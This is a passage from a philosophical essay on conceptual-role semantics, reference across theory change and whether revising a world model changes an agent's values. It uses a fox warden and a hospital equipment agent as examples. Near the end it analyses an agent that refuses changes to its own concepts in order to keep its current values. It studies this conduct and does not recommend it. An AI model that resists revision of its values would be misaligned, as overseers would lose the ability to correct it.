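2. It works out the support for each link. Fox–X gets support from dog–Y, because fox is about as far from dog as X is from Y. In general, a link between A and B gets this much support from a link between A′ and B′:

   e^(−|distance from A to A′ − distance from B to B′|) × the strength of A′–B′

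The algorithm adds these up and divides by one less than the number of concepts in the smaller system.
3. It calculates the competition, the average strength of the rival links. For fox–X these are fox–Y, fox–Z, dog–X and hen–X.
4. It combines the two into a net input, N = 0.4 × support − 0.6 × competition. A link of strength C moves up to C + N(1 − C) if N is positive, or down to C + NC if N is negative.
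5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 (4,000 times in the main simulations) and accepts every link that ends above 0.55.

If all nine links start at 0.5, the support for fox–X is 0.46, against 0.28 for fox–Y and for fox–Z. The competition is 0.5 for every link, so all of them weaken in the first round, but fox–X falls less, to 0.44, while the other two fall to 0.41. As the wrong links weaken, they compete less and lend less support to each other. After about six rounds the right links begin to grow towards 1, while the rest shrink towards 0.

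In the simulations, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane to stand for one person's concepts, then copied the points and shifted each copy slightly to stand for a second person's. In *The Role of Roles in Translating Across Conceptual Systems*, they report testing seven levels of this noise, from 0 to 0.6%, and six sizes of system, from 3 concepts to 15, and running each of the 42 combinations 1,000 times. They counted a run as successful only if the algorithm matched every concept correctly.

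Larger systems were usually easier to match. With 0.3% noise, the algorithm succeeded in fewer than half of the runs with 3 concepts, but in 74% with 5 and 92% with 15. Each additional concept is one more that can be mismatched, but its distances from the other concepts also help to tell them apart. The instability argument implies the opposite trend, because on that argument a bigger web only adds ways for two systems to differ. The algorithm nearly always found all the matches or none.

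It also worked when one person had concepts that the other lacked. It found a pattern of three concepts inside a system of seven. When two systems of four concepts had three in common, it matched those three and left the fourth in each system unmatched. This is the correct result if, for example, only Joan has the concept of a truffle and only John has the concept of a morel.

But these results involve very little noise. When the noise rose from 0.3% to 0.6%, the success rate with 15 concepts fell from 92% to 17%. That is still far better than guessing, which would succeed less than once in a trillion tries, but nobody knows how much noise separates two real people, and it seems unlikely to be under 1%. However, real concepts can be matched using more than a single number for similarity. *A Graph Matching Algorithm and its Application to Conceptual System Translation* (Feng, Goldstone and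 Menkov, 2005) extends the algorithm to several kinds of relation at once, including directional ones such as cause and effect.

No amount of tuning lets the algorithm reliably match concepts whose positions are symmetric. If fox and dog in the small example were both at a distance of 5 from hen, swapping them would leave every distance in the system unchanged. No procedure that uses only the distances could then identify which of Ben's concepts is fox, and the algorithm's choice would depend on the small random differences in the starting strengths. Two concepts can have the same set of distances to the others without being symmetric in this way. Goldstone and Rogosky tried a system of five concepts in which two, A and E, both had distances of 187, 278, 333 and 400 to the others. The algorithm still distinguished them every time, because A's near neighbour and E's near neighbour had different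 neighbours of their own.

A hint from outside can break such a tie and also improve the other matches. With 15 concepts and 0.6% noise, the algorithm got 31% of the matches right. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave it one correct match at the start, as if both people had used the same word or pointed at the same thing. Accuracy rose far above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if the hint had helped with that match alone. In another simulation, they let the algorithm use the points' absolute positions, which stood for perceptible features such as size and brightness. Relations alone did better than positions alone, and an equal mixture of the two did best.

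Pollock (2020), in *Holism, conceptual role, and conceptual similarity*, uses perception to answer Fodor and Lepore directly. Pollock is a holist who holds that content depends only on what is inside the thinker, and so cannot start from shared concepts or shared objects. But two thinkers can have similar perceptual representations, and we can compare their concepts through the perceptual representations connected to them. This is most plausible for concepts like "fox" and "red". A concept like "positron" is connected to perception only through long, indirect chains, and a physicist who changes theories may change many of the links.

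### Is the charge met?

The circularity charge was that nobody can define similarity of role without first assuming sameness of content. ABSURDIST shows that it can be done. The algorithm makes no assumption about whether Ann's "animal" means what Ben's does. It assumes only that the relation of psychological distance is common to both of them, and a psychologist can measure that relation without Ann and Ben needing to share a concept of it. If holists needed to prove to Fodor and Lepore that such a definition is possible, they now have the proof.

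As Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge, however, matching two concepts doesn't tell us what either means. If the distances among some chess openings happened to equal those among Ann's farm animals, the algorithm would match the openings to the animals. A match is also all or nothing, as they intended, because they wanted to explain why people say without qualification that John and Joan both have the concept of a mushroom, even though only Joan knows about spores. The algorithm therefore finds a concept's counterpart without measuring how similar the two are. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation does measure similarity, but only between whole systems. One could combine the two methods by matching concepts first and then comparing the matched concepts' distances one by one. In the example, fox and X differ by 0.1 in both of their distances, and dog and Y by 0.1 and 0.2.

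A holist could then put a number on how similar two meanings are. Fodor and Lepore doubt that the number would be useful, because things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which. An imitation diamond is very like a diamond, and a landscape with a tiger in it may be very like one without, but in each case a small overall difference makes a large difference to what a sensible person wants or does. Fodor and Lepore conclude that explanations of action need contents that are the same. Someone who wants P and believes that P won't happen without Q tries to bring about Q, but only if P is the same in the desire and the belief.

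That conclusion seems too strong. Ann's desires and beliefs at a given moment can contain the same concept, whatever Ben's concept is like, and the rule about P and Q can hold of Ann and of Ben separately. Sameness over time is more of a concern, because a goal has to guide action for years and many small differences may add up. As for communication between people, Pollock argues in *Mental content, holism and communication* that the holist's account of how it succeeds, often thought untenable, is more plausible than its rivals'.

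The diamond and tiger examples still show that an overall score isn't enough. Some relations have to count for more than others, and none of these methods gives a reason for choosing which ones. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree that being well read matters in judging philosophers and engineers. One thinks it matters for philosophers but hardly at all for engineers, and the other thinks the opposite. How similar are their concepts of an engineer? Block suggested in 1986 that meanings could be similar on several dimensions, but as Brigandt complains, this doesn't help until somebody says what the dimensions are. Neuroscientists have much the same problem, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* says it is too much to ask for a single metric to measure similarity in every experiment.

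The weights given to connections can determine what happens to a goal. Suppose the warden's old concept of a fox had ten connections, six to looks and behaviour and four to ancestry and breeding. Once a second species that looks just like the first is discovered, two new concepts could replace the old one. "Fox of either species" keeps all six connections to looks and behaviour but only one of the four to ancestry and breeding. "Red fox" keeps all four connections to ancestry and breeding but only two of the six to looks and behaviour, because the warden can no longer infer from an animal's looks that it is a red fox.

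| Successor to "fox" | All connections count equally | Ancestry counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Fox of either species | 7 of 10 (0.70) | 8 of 14 (0.57) |
| Red fox | 6 of 10 (0.60) | 10 of 14 (0.71) |

With equal weights, the goal "Protect the foxes" carries over to both species. If ancestry counts double, the goal carries over to only one, and the warden may leave the other to starve. The goal was supposed to explain the warden's past decisions, but those decisions don't show which weights are right. The warden made them all while believing that whatever looked like a fox in that valley was a red fox, and so never had to choose between the two species.

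## Does reference stay fixed when the theory changes?

Comparing roles didn't settle which animals the warden's old goal covered, because the answer depended on how much each connection counted. We could instead ask what "fox" refers to. If it refers to the same animals before and after a discovery, the warden is still talking about the same things, however much else has changed. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether words keep their referents when theories change.

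### Kuhn and Feyerabend

In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each argued that an old theory and its successor can be "incommensurable". They meant, in part, that the two theories use the same words for different things. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton 2010) collects the main passages.

Physicists often say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's at low speeds. Kuhn replied that the derived laws only look like Newton's, because their symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities. Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass can turn into energy, so Kuhn thought they must be different quantities even at speeds where they give the same measurements. He also thought that the people who called Copernicus mad for claiming that the earth moves weren't simply wrong, because a fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth".

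Feyerabend gave a general argument:

1. Some of the principles that fix the meanings of an old theory's terms contradict the new theory.
2. People who adopt the new theory give up those principles.
3. So they give up the old meanings too.

One of Feyerabend's examples is temperature. In classical thermodynamics, heat never flows by itself from a cold body to a hot one. In statistical physics, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, it can, although the chance is tiny for anything big enough to see. Feyerabend concluded that the two theories have different concepts of temperature.

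Even if this argument is right about meaning, the words may still refer to the same things after the theory changes. Friedman points out, in a paper on simultaneity, that whether a sentence is true depends on what its words refer to. Suppose a Newtonian physicist says that two events are simultaneous in a certain frame of reference, such as the frame of someone standing on the ground. If "simultaneous in this frame" refers to the same relation in both theories, the remark can be true in Einstein's theory as well as Newton's.

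The Newtonian also believes that events simultaneous in one frame are simultaneous in every other. This is false but nearly true. If two events 1,000 km apart along a railway line are simultaneous for someone on the ground, they are about a billionth of a second apart for a passenger moving along the line at 360 km/h. We can call the Newtonian's belief nearly true only if "simultaneous" refers to the same thing in both theories. But when the Newtonian says "simultaneous" without meaning any particular frame, the word refers to nothing, because relativity contains no relation of simultaneity that is independent of a frame.

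Kuhn later defined incommensurability as the lack of a common language into which both theories can be fully translated, so some statements of the older theory can't be expressed in the language of its successor. This is a weaker claim, since two theories could share many referents and still not be fully translatable.

### Water

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can keep its referent even when its users' beliefs about that referent change completely. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. The liquid looks and behaves just like water in ordinary conditions, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish the two liquids, and an Earth speaker and a Twin Earth speaker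 could have had all the same beliefs and feelings about what they called "water". But the Earth speaker was referring to H₂O and the Twin Earth speaker to XYZ, just as their descendants were in 1950.

On Putnam's account, a speaker can define "water" by pointing to a glass of it and saying "This is water". Anything else is water if it is the same liquid as the sample. The definition assumes that the sample is the same liquid as most of what the speaker's community calls "water", so it fails if the glass contains gin. Finding out what makes two samples the same liquid may take centuries of science. A traveller from Earth would have called XYZ "water" in 1750 but not in 1850. On this account, the word's meaning didn't change between those dates, and the 1750 traveller was wrong about which liquids are the same.

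Other people can also keep a speaker's reference steady. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his linguistic community could. He called this the division of linguistic labour. The warden can rely on zoologists in the same way, though an agent working alone with its own concepts can't.

The causal theory works best for things we can point to, but even then pointing isn't quite enough. If someone points at a cat and says "cat", the word might apply to cats, to furry things or to all living things. Philosophers call this the "qua" problem. The speaker needs some description to specify the kind, and that description may come from a theory. Norton notes that the problem is worse for "temperature", since pointing at a hot oven doesn't pick out temperature at all.

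A word can also change its referent despite an unbroken causal history. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but European travellers misunderstood the name and came to use it for the island. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* concludes that words such as "water" can change reference too, but that Kuhn and his supporters haven't conclusively shown that changes of theory cause this.

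Norton has another explanation of why reference is often stable, which doesn't depend on the causal theory. If a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5 grams, there are ten coins in it. The weight is slightly off, but no other number of coins fits as well. In the same way, a partly false description can pick out the right thing if nothing else fits it nearly as well. Jews, Christians and Muslims hold contradictory beliefs about Jerusalem, but they all refer to the same city, because no other city nearby could fit their descriptions. Mathematical functions are different, because changing a function's definition even slightly usually gives you another function.

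Reference is stable when the possible referents are "sparse", in Norton's term, and unstable when they are "dense". Norton thinks Kuhn and Feyerabend treated them as dense because they believed theories partly create the things they describe. If the world instead contains only a few quantities that could be temperature or mass, small errors in a theory won't change what these words refer to.

### Phlogiston

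A theory of reference also has to allow for words that refer to nothing. Chemists used "phlogiston" for the substance they thought was responsible for burning. If a word referred to whatever had the right effects, "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen, which helps things burn. But phlogiston was supposed to leave a burning object, and oxygen combines with it. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao combines descriptive and causal theories because purely descriptive ones can't explain how a term keeps its referent when the theory changes, while critics say that purely causal ones make reference too easy.

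Philip Kitcher holds that what a term refers to can vary from one use to the next. This fits his general view, set out in *Genes* (Kitcher, 1982), that scientists gradually come to understand better what they have been talking about all along. A term's "reference potential" is the set of ways its uses can get a referent. Joseph Priestley made oxygen by heating a compound of mercury, and called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was air without its phlogiston. On Kitcher's view, the phrase referred to oxygen when Priestley was describing the gas in his apparatus, but to nothing when he was talking about whatever is left after phlogiston leaves air.

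This allows Priestley to have said many true things about oxygen while believing a false theory. But it is hard to find a principled way to decide which of his uses referred to oxygen, because he thought he was talking about the same gas every time. If he said that dephlogisticated air was pleasant to breathe, he may have been thinking of both the gas in the jar and air without phlogiston. We could count a use as referring whenever that makes his remark true, but then we couldn't use successful reference to explain why he got so much right.

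Some writers think that terms in phlogiston theory referred more often than this. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that some central terms can count as referring, because the theory partly described real causal structure. Phlogiston chemists were right, for example, that burning and rusting are the same kind of process. Lewowicz (2009) argues that even "phlogiston" had a referent, fire matter, which Lavoisier kept in his own theory as "caloric". If so, Lavoisier's theory included what the phlogiston chemists were talking about. But modern physics does not include caloric, so by our standards the word had no referent, despite its continuous history.

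### Defining a term by the role its theory gives it

David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) gives a general method for working out what a new theory's terms refer to. The method builds on work by Frank Ramsey and on Carnap's device, which lets modern chemists deny that phlogiston exists.

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, T(t₁, …, tₙ). Here t₁ to tₙ are the new terms, and people already understood all the other words.
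2. Replace the new terms with variables, to get "There are things x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ)". This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, which claims that something plays the roles the theory describes without using any of the new terms.
3. Look for things that play those roles. If exactly one set of things does, t₁ names the first of them, t₂ the second, and so on.

Lewis says the new terms name nothing if nothing plays the roles or comes close, as with "phlogiston". They also name nothing if several sets of things play the roles, because any choice between the sets would be arbitrary. He thinks scientists can reasonably hope to avoid the second case.

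Hardly any past theory was exactly right, so a strict version of the method would leave most old terms without a referent. Lewis therefore suggests that a term could name whatever comes nearest to playing its role, if it comes near enough. For example, in 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unknown planet, which he placed about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Neptune is about 30 times as far away, but nothing else comes close to what he described, so he was talking about Neptune. Later he explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another planet, which became known as Vulcan. Nothing there fits his description even roughly, so "Vulcan" refers to nothing.

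"Near enough" needs a cut-off, as it did when we were comparing roles. Lewis hopes to avoid setting one by supposing that the term was really introduced by a slightly weaker theory, which the nearest candidate fits exactly. But then we have to choose which of the original theory's claims to leave out. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing decides which of a theory's assumptions define its terms, but argues that this doesn't normally matter, because the terms usually still have a definite reference. For example, we needn't decide whether the distance was part of Le Verrier's definition of his planet, since the planet is Neptune either way.

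Lewis's method also relies on people's existing vocabulary staying fixed. If a new theory changes the meanings of all the old words, as a radical holist would say it does, we can't use them to find out what the new words mean. A holist could still use the method if the old words at least keep their referents.

### Newton's mass

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field discussed a term that has two good candidates for its referent. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, two quantities resemble Newton's mass. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the same whatever its speed. Its relativistic mass is its momentum divided by its velocity, which at speed v is

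m₀/√(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. If two such bodies collide head on at that speed and stick together, and no energy escapes, the resulting lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kg. So rest masses don't simply add up, but relativistic masses do.

Newtonian physicists believed all of the first four claims in this table.

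| Claim | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| Bodies that stick together have the sum of their masses | False | True |
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | True | False |
| The Moon has more mass than an apple | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass doesn't depend on speed | False | False |

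Each candidate makes some important Newtonian beliefs true and others false, and Field thinks that nothing in how Newtonians used the word decides between them. If "mass" referred to nothing, Newton never said anything true about the mass of the Moon. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Field's view, the Newtonians' word partially referred to both quantities. A sentence is then true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. Otherwise there is no fact about whether it is true. The sentence in the last row of the table is therefore definitely false, although neither of its halves is definitely false.

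Field restates the argument in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* with an older example. Before Newton, people who called one thing heavier than another didn't distinguish mass from weight. A large rock on the Moon can have more mass than a small one on Earth but weigh less, so there is no fact about whether it is "heavier" in their sense. Our own terms may also be indeterminate in ways we can't yet detect. Field suspects that this is true of some terms in Einstein's theory of gravitation, which physicists expect to replace at very small scales.

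Many people think that Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass alone. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) takes this view, on which Newton was wrong to think that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. Most physicists today also reject relativistic mass, and *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability* (2018) calls it unnecessary. These are good reasons to use "mass" for rest mass now, but weaker evidence about what Newton's word referred to.

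Norton argues that both theories must refer to the same property, because at low speeds they assign the same mass to the Moon and use it in almost identical laws. But Field's two candidates are also almost the same at low speeds. For the Moon orbiting the Earth, they differ by about six parts in a trillion. We can't tell from the agreement between the theories which quantity Newton meant, so in this case the possible referents aren't sparse enough.

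Even if Field is right, the break is much smaller than the one Kuhn described. Newton's word "mass" referred partly to each of two quantities that relativity still recognises, so it didn't come to refer to something new. Most of what a Newtonian astronomer would say about how the masses of planets compare is true of both quantities.

### Can role and reference come apart?

Two-factor theories such as Block's combine a changeable role with a more stable reference. The narrow content of "water" changed between 1750 and 1950, as people connected it with hydrogen and oxygen, while its wide content stayed the same. Two sentences can also have the same wide content but different narrow content. Someone who knows no chemistry, for example, may believe "Water is wet" but not "H₂O is wet".

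Fodor and Lepore asked what holds the two factors together, and why a word couldn't have the role of "water" but refer to the number four. Block begins to answer this in his 1986 paper, where he says that a word's narrow meaning determines a function from contexts to referents. The function for "I" takes each speaker to that speaker. Similarly, two teenagers who are exact duplicates, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, can both think "Michael Jackson struts", each about the singer on their own planet.

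For "water", the function might give H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, but it wouldn't give the number four anywhere, because numbers don't fall as rain or fill lakes. This answers Fodor and Lepore for words like "water", as long as someone can say how a role determines such a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their worry is greatest for theories on which the way people identify a thing has nothing to do with what their word for it refers to, so that the role is merely associated with the referent.

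But Block's answer also makes reference less stable, because if a term's role helps to determine its referent, a big enough change in the role could change the referent too. Denying that the role helps to determine the referent would protect reference from changes in belief, but it would leave Fodor and Lepore's question unanswered. The best position for a two-factor theorist seems to be that the role does help, but many different roles can give the same referent in the actual world, so most changes of belief don't change reference. This is another many-to-one relation of the kind Jackman described, and the referent stays the same only as long as the new role doesn't fit something else better.

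David Chalmers has a related theory, which is now more popular than the older two-factor views, according to the encyclopedia. It also includes a kind of narrow content, which is the same for people on Earth and Twin Earth. But on his theory, roles at most help explain why a word has its content, and aren't themselves the content. So meaning doesn't have to change on his theory whenever a role does, but the theory can't be used to defend the claim that meanings are roles.

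### Brandom's social and normative replies

Brandom tries to get stability from inferences instead of reference. In one version of his reply, the meaning of "gold" depends on the inferences that a whole community endorses. Two members can then mean the same thing by the word despite their different beliefs, and can disagree about gold. A member can also change their mind without changing the word's meaning.

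But communities change their minds too. If experts decide which inferences determine a word's meaning, and some expert changes a belief every day, every word in the language could get a new meaning every day. So the social reply is better at explaining how people at one time can mean the same thing than at explaining how anyone's meaning survives a change of theory. We also have to say who belongs to the community, and whether the majority or the experts decide which inferences matter.

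On the other version, meaning depends on the inferences people ought to make. Chemists may change their minds about gold's atomic number, but the number they ought to infer stays the same. But some of these inferences depend on facts that change, such as whether gold is cheaper than platinum. Gold overtook platinum in price in the 2010s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can understand "Susan loves gold" without knowing whether it dates from before or after such a change. It suggests that Brandom could appeal to similarity, since most of the inferences one ought to make about gold stayed the same.

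If the good inferences are the ones that preserve truth, the normative reply also depends on there being something for the word to refer to. Gold has an atomic number whatever anyone believes, so there is a correct inference for chemists to discover. But phlogiston did not exist, so nothing made one inference about its weight better than another for someone in 1750. The normative reply therefore gives stability in roughly the same cases as reference does.

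### What a representation was made to track

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski suggests a version of "teleosemantics", which explains meaning by purpose. In his version, a representation means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. A map carries information about a city, and the city also carries information about the map, but the map is about the city because someone adjusted it to fit the city. The theory allows for mistakes, since a badly drawn map was still meant to fit the city. It also makes meaning fairly local, because meaning depends on what a particular symbol was adjusted to fit and not on how well the whole map matches the world. But it doesn't settle the hardest cases, such as whether Newtonians used "mass" to refer to rest mass or relativistic mass. They adjusted their use of the word to fit observations of slow bodies, for which the two are almost equal,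 so the adjustments didn't tie the word to one rather than the other.

### When reference keeps content steady

Reference can keep a word's content steady through a change of theory only if the word had a referent and the new theory still includes it. The new theory can give the thing a different name or stop treating it as fundamental. For example, chemists who describe water as H₂O still think water exists. But people can judge whether a word had a referent only by the theory they now hold. On Lewowicz's account, Lavoisier thought that fire matter existed, so he would have wrongly said that "phlogiston" had a referent.

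Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a test for whether a term in physics refers that we can apply without knowing the next theory. A term refers if we can specify its referent within the range of conditions where the present theory is accurate. This protects the term from discoveries made outside that range, such as how bodies behave near the speed of light. But what we now treat as one thing could still turn out to be two in the next theory.

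For the warden, who discovers two species of fox in the valley, the answer may depend on how people there had used the word. If nineteen out of twenty animals they called "foxes" were red foxes, and "fox" means "the same species as most of these", then it always referred to red foxes, and calling the others foxes was a mistake, like calling Putnam's glass of gin "water". If the two species were equally common among those animals, the word may have referred partly to each. But if "fox" meant only "the same general kind of animal as these", both species were foxes all along. The animals don't determine which of these relations the warden had in mind, and until the discovery the warden had no reason to choose.

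## If meaning is role, does every revision of a world model change what an agent values?

The discovery of a second species of fox was a big enough surprise to make the warden wonder what the old goal had been. On radical holism, even finding a new hole in the fence would change the goal, along with everything else the warden values. The argument goes like this:

1. If the content of a value changes, the agent has a different value.
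2. The total roles of the concepts in a value fix its content, so any change in those roles changes the content.
3. Any revision of a world model changes the total role of every concept.
4. So any revision of a world model changes every value.

In a blog post on what makes an ontology good, srconstantin says that a change of ontology is in general a change of values. The post's examples support a weaker claim, that gaining or losing a concept means gaining or losing a possible value. You can't give priority to civil rights if you don't think they exist, and people who had never heard of other planets couldn't want to explore them. But someone who learns about other planets can still want everything they wanted before.

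### Testing the premises

Premise 3 assumes that all of an agent's concepts belong to one web. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, describes the web that fixes a belief's content as a whole theory or group of theories, which could be less than everything the thinker believes. If an agent's physics and cookery are separate theories, a discovery in physics needn't change what the agent means by "soup". The premise also depends on how we define roles. If we define them by Field's current probabilities, learning one fact changes the role of nearly every sentence, but if we define them by initial probabilities, ordinary learning changes no roles.

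Premise 2 is radical holism. Moderate holists deny that every change of role changes content, and molecularists deny that the whole role counts.

Premise 1 is ambiguous between narrow and wide content, although it looks obviously true. Block accepts holism only for narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, narrow content has no truth conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this is not really content, because thoughts are essentially true or false. The objection is even stronger for goals, because nothing would count as achieving a goal that had only narrow content.

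Suppose a cook wants more table salt in the soup, and then learns that table salt is sodium chloride. The desire's narrow content has changed, since the cook can now connect it with chemistry. But its wide content hasn't changed, because the same soup would satisfy the desire before and after. It would be odd to say that the cook now wants something else. So premise 1 is plausible for wide content but doubtful for narrow content, and premise 2 is plausible, if at all, only for narrow content. For a theorist like Block, the argument fails because it works only if "content" means the same thing in both premises. A holist who thinks internal role is the whole of content can avoid this objection, but must explain what it takes for a goal to be achieved.

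### Preferences over propositions

The problem remains even if we describe what an agent values without using the agent's words. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent's preferences rank propositions, and a proposition doesn't change its meaning as a sentence can. But the agent still has to store its goal in some form, and the stored sentence may express a different proposition after the agent revises its world model.

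Which revisions change an agent's values depends on what a proposition is. If a proposition is the set of possible situations in which a sentence is true, a cook who wants more table salt in the soup still wants the same thing after learning that table salt is sodium chloride, because every situation with more of one in the soup is a situation with more of the other. But this definition also treats some very different desires as the same. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and was horrified by the thought of marrying his mother, though Jocasta was his mother.

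Jeffrey's theory can describe what happened to Oedipus without saying that his values changed. Let u(w) be how good the agent thinks a fully described situation w is. The desirability of a proposition A is then the average over the situations in which A might come true, weighted by their probabilities:

desirability of A = Σ p(w | A) × u(w)

Suppose Oedipus assigns a utility of 10 to marrying an unrelated queen and −100 to marrying his mother. At first he thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Jocasta is his mother, so the desirability of marrying her is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100, or 9.89. When he learns the truth, it falls to −100. His preference has reversed, but his utility function u hasn't changed, because he has only learned which situation he was in.

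An agent can revise its beliefs, and even reverse its preferences between propositions, without changing how it ranks fully described situations. A change in that ranking is a much better candidate for a change of values than either of these. But we can compare the rankings before and after a revision only if the descriptions keep their meanings, and a radical holist will deny that they do.

### Five heartbeats or three healthy patients

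Suppose an agent allocates equipment in a hospital and wants as many patients as possible to be alive. It has always counted patients as alive if their hearts were beating. During a power failure it can keep only one of two wards running.

| | Hearts beating | Brains functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: five patients on ventilators | 5 | 0 |
| Option B: three healthy patients | 3 | 3 |

If "alive" means having a heartbeat, option A wins 5 to 3. Now suppose the agent revises its model of the human body, makes the brain central to it, and counts patients as alive only if their brains function. Option B then wins 3 to 0, although the agent would still state its goal in the same words.

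In a different revision, the agent stops believing that the brain starts each heartbeat and learns that a patch of cells in the heart does. This changes many inferences involving "heart", "brain" and "alive". But the agent still counts the same patients as alive, prefers A to B by 5 to 3, and ranks every other pair of outcomes as before.

A radical holist says that the agent's value changed both times. A holist who relies on similarity can say that it changed only slightly, but may still have trouble telling the two cases apart. If "alive" had 100 equally important connections and each discovery altered two of them, each new concept would share 98% of the old one's connections, even though only one discovery reverses the agent's choice.

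For a molecularist, whether the agent's value has changed depends on the core meaning of "alive". If the core includes having a heartbeat, the agent that switches to a brain-based test has a new value, though it still uses the same word. If the core is only that a living body works as a single organism, the agent has kept its value and corrected a mistake about which bodies do that. In either case, learning where heartbeats start doesn't change the value.

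If reference fixes content, whether the revision changed the content of "alive" depends on what the word referred to before. *How Not to Change the Subject* (Haslanger 2020) distinguishes two ways of improving a concept whose content depends on the outside world. Epistemic improvement gives us a better understanding of what we were already talking about, while semantic improvement changes the content. The agent's revision was epistemic if "alive" had always referred to a condition that requires a working brain. But before ventilators, a person's heart and brain nearly always stopped within minutes of each other, so people's use of the word fitted both this condition and one that requires a working heart instead. Perhaps "alive" partially referred to each, as Field thought Newton's "mass" partially referred to two different quantities. In that case, the healthy patients were definitely alive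 in the old sense, but there was no fact about whether the five on ventilators were.

Doctors faced this question when ventilators became common. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death. People can still disagree about whether the committee recognised what death had always been or redefined the word.

If the agent corrected a mistake, choosing A would have been an error by its own earlier standards, and anyone who shared its goal should welcome the revision. If it instead replaced one value with another, A was the right choice by the old goal, and the five patients die because the agent abandoned that goal.

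Radical holism makes the first possibility hard to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that holists can seem committed to counting all of a speaker's beliefs as true, since all of them help to determine what the speaker means. The agent would then have been right that the five were alive in its old sense of "alive", and would now be right that they are not alive in its new sense. If an agent can't be wrong about what fulfils its goal, it has no reason to investigate.

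The verdict also determines whether the agent should protect its current concept. On srconstantin's account, an agent predicts what it would do after a proposed change to itself and judges the results by its current values. That is why a decent person refuses a pill that would make them a contented sociopath. But the hospital agent can apply the same rule to its concept of life. By the heartbeat standard, adopting the brain standard would lead it to choose B and lose two lives. By the brain standard, going back would lose three. An agent following this rule will therefore refuse to switch, whichever concept it starts with. Refusing protects the agent's value if the switch would replace that value, but it preserves a mistake if the switch would be a correction.

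### If all learning is drift

If every revision of a world model changes every value, then someone who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo has undergone value drift, and so has someone who takes the sociopath pill. People who worry about value drift want to distinguish the second person from the first. If the term applies to both, we can no longer infer from it that anyone has lost a goal.

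It would also be useless for designing agents, because the only way to prevent drift in this sense is to prevent learning. An agent that never learned anything could not pursue its goals.

A holist can reply that all learning changes values but some changes are much larger than others, just as every meal changes a person's weight but doctors can still recognise dangerous weight loss. This reply is fair, but it makes how much a value has changed the interesting question, and the argument from holism doesn't answer it. The premises would be just as true if learning about elephants changed a person's values more than the pill did.

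Showing that the argument's conclusion is trivial doesn't refute it, since a true conclusion can be useless. But it does show that the argument is no reason for alarm, and the argument is no reason for complacency either. Even if all learning is drift and most learning is harmless, it doesn't follow that drift isn't much of a problem. Calling the elephant fact "drift" doesn't make the pill any safer, or show whether the hospital agent was right to let the five patients die.

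### Measuring drift by changed choices

Perhaps we should look at choices instead of meanings. We could offer an agent the same pairs of options before and after a revision and count how many of its choices change. In the hospital, adopting the brain standard would reverse the agent's choice between A and B, while learning where heartbeats start would change no choices. This approach should appeal to role theorists because a concept's role in decisions is part of its conceptual role, though the measure ignores the other parts.

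But choices can change even when values don't. Oedipus would have chosen differently had he known who Jocasta was. To exclude such cases, we have to describe each option's outcome so completely that the agent's other beliefs make no difference. The agent also has to understand the description both before and after the revision. An agent can understand "three patients with functioning brains" under either standard of life. If the new model contained only particles and fields, however, we might not be able to offer the agent the same choice before and after the revision. The measure therefore works less well the more the ontology changes.

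The result also depends on which choices we test. If the hospital gives its agent 1,000 pairs of options and only two of them involve a patient with a heartbeat and no brain function, at most 0.2% of its choices can change. In a test made up entirely of such cases, most of its choices might change. Before ventilators existed, a test using real patients would probably have found no difference between an agent with the heartbeat concept and one with the brain concept, even if the two agents wanted different things.

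We also can't tell from choices alone whether the change was one of content or of attitude. A second agent might still count the five patients as alive but no longer care about people who will never wake up, and it would also choose B. If we think B is the wrong choice, we should discuss biology and the definition of death with the first agent, and ethics with the second. Asking them to explain their choices would help, but we would again be relying on what their words mean.

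### How small changes add up

Even if we had a good measure of change, limiting the size of each change wouldn't guarantee that an agent kept its values. We can represent what an agent values as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each thing it might care about. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose each revision turns the arrow by 5 degrees, always in the same direction.

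| Number of revisions | Angle from the original | Cosine with the previous arrow | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5° | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 30° | 0.996 | 0.866 |
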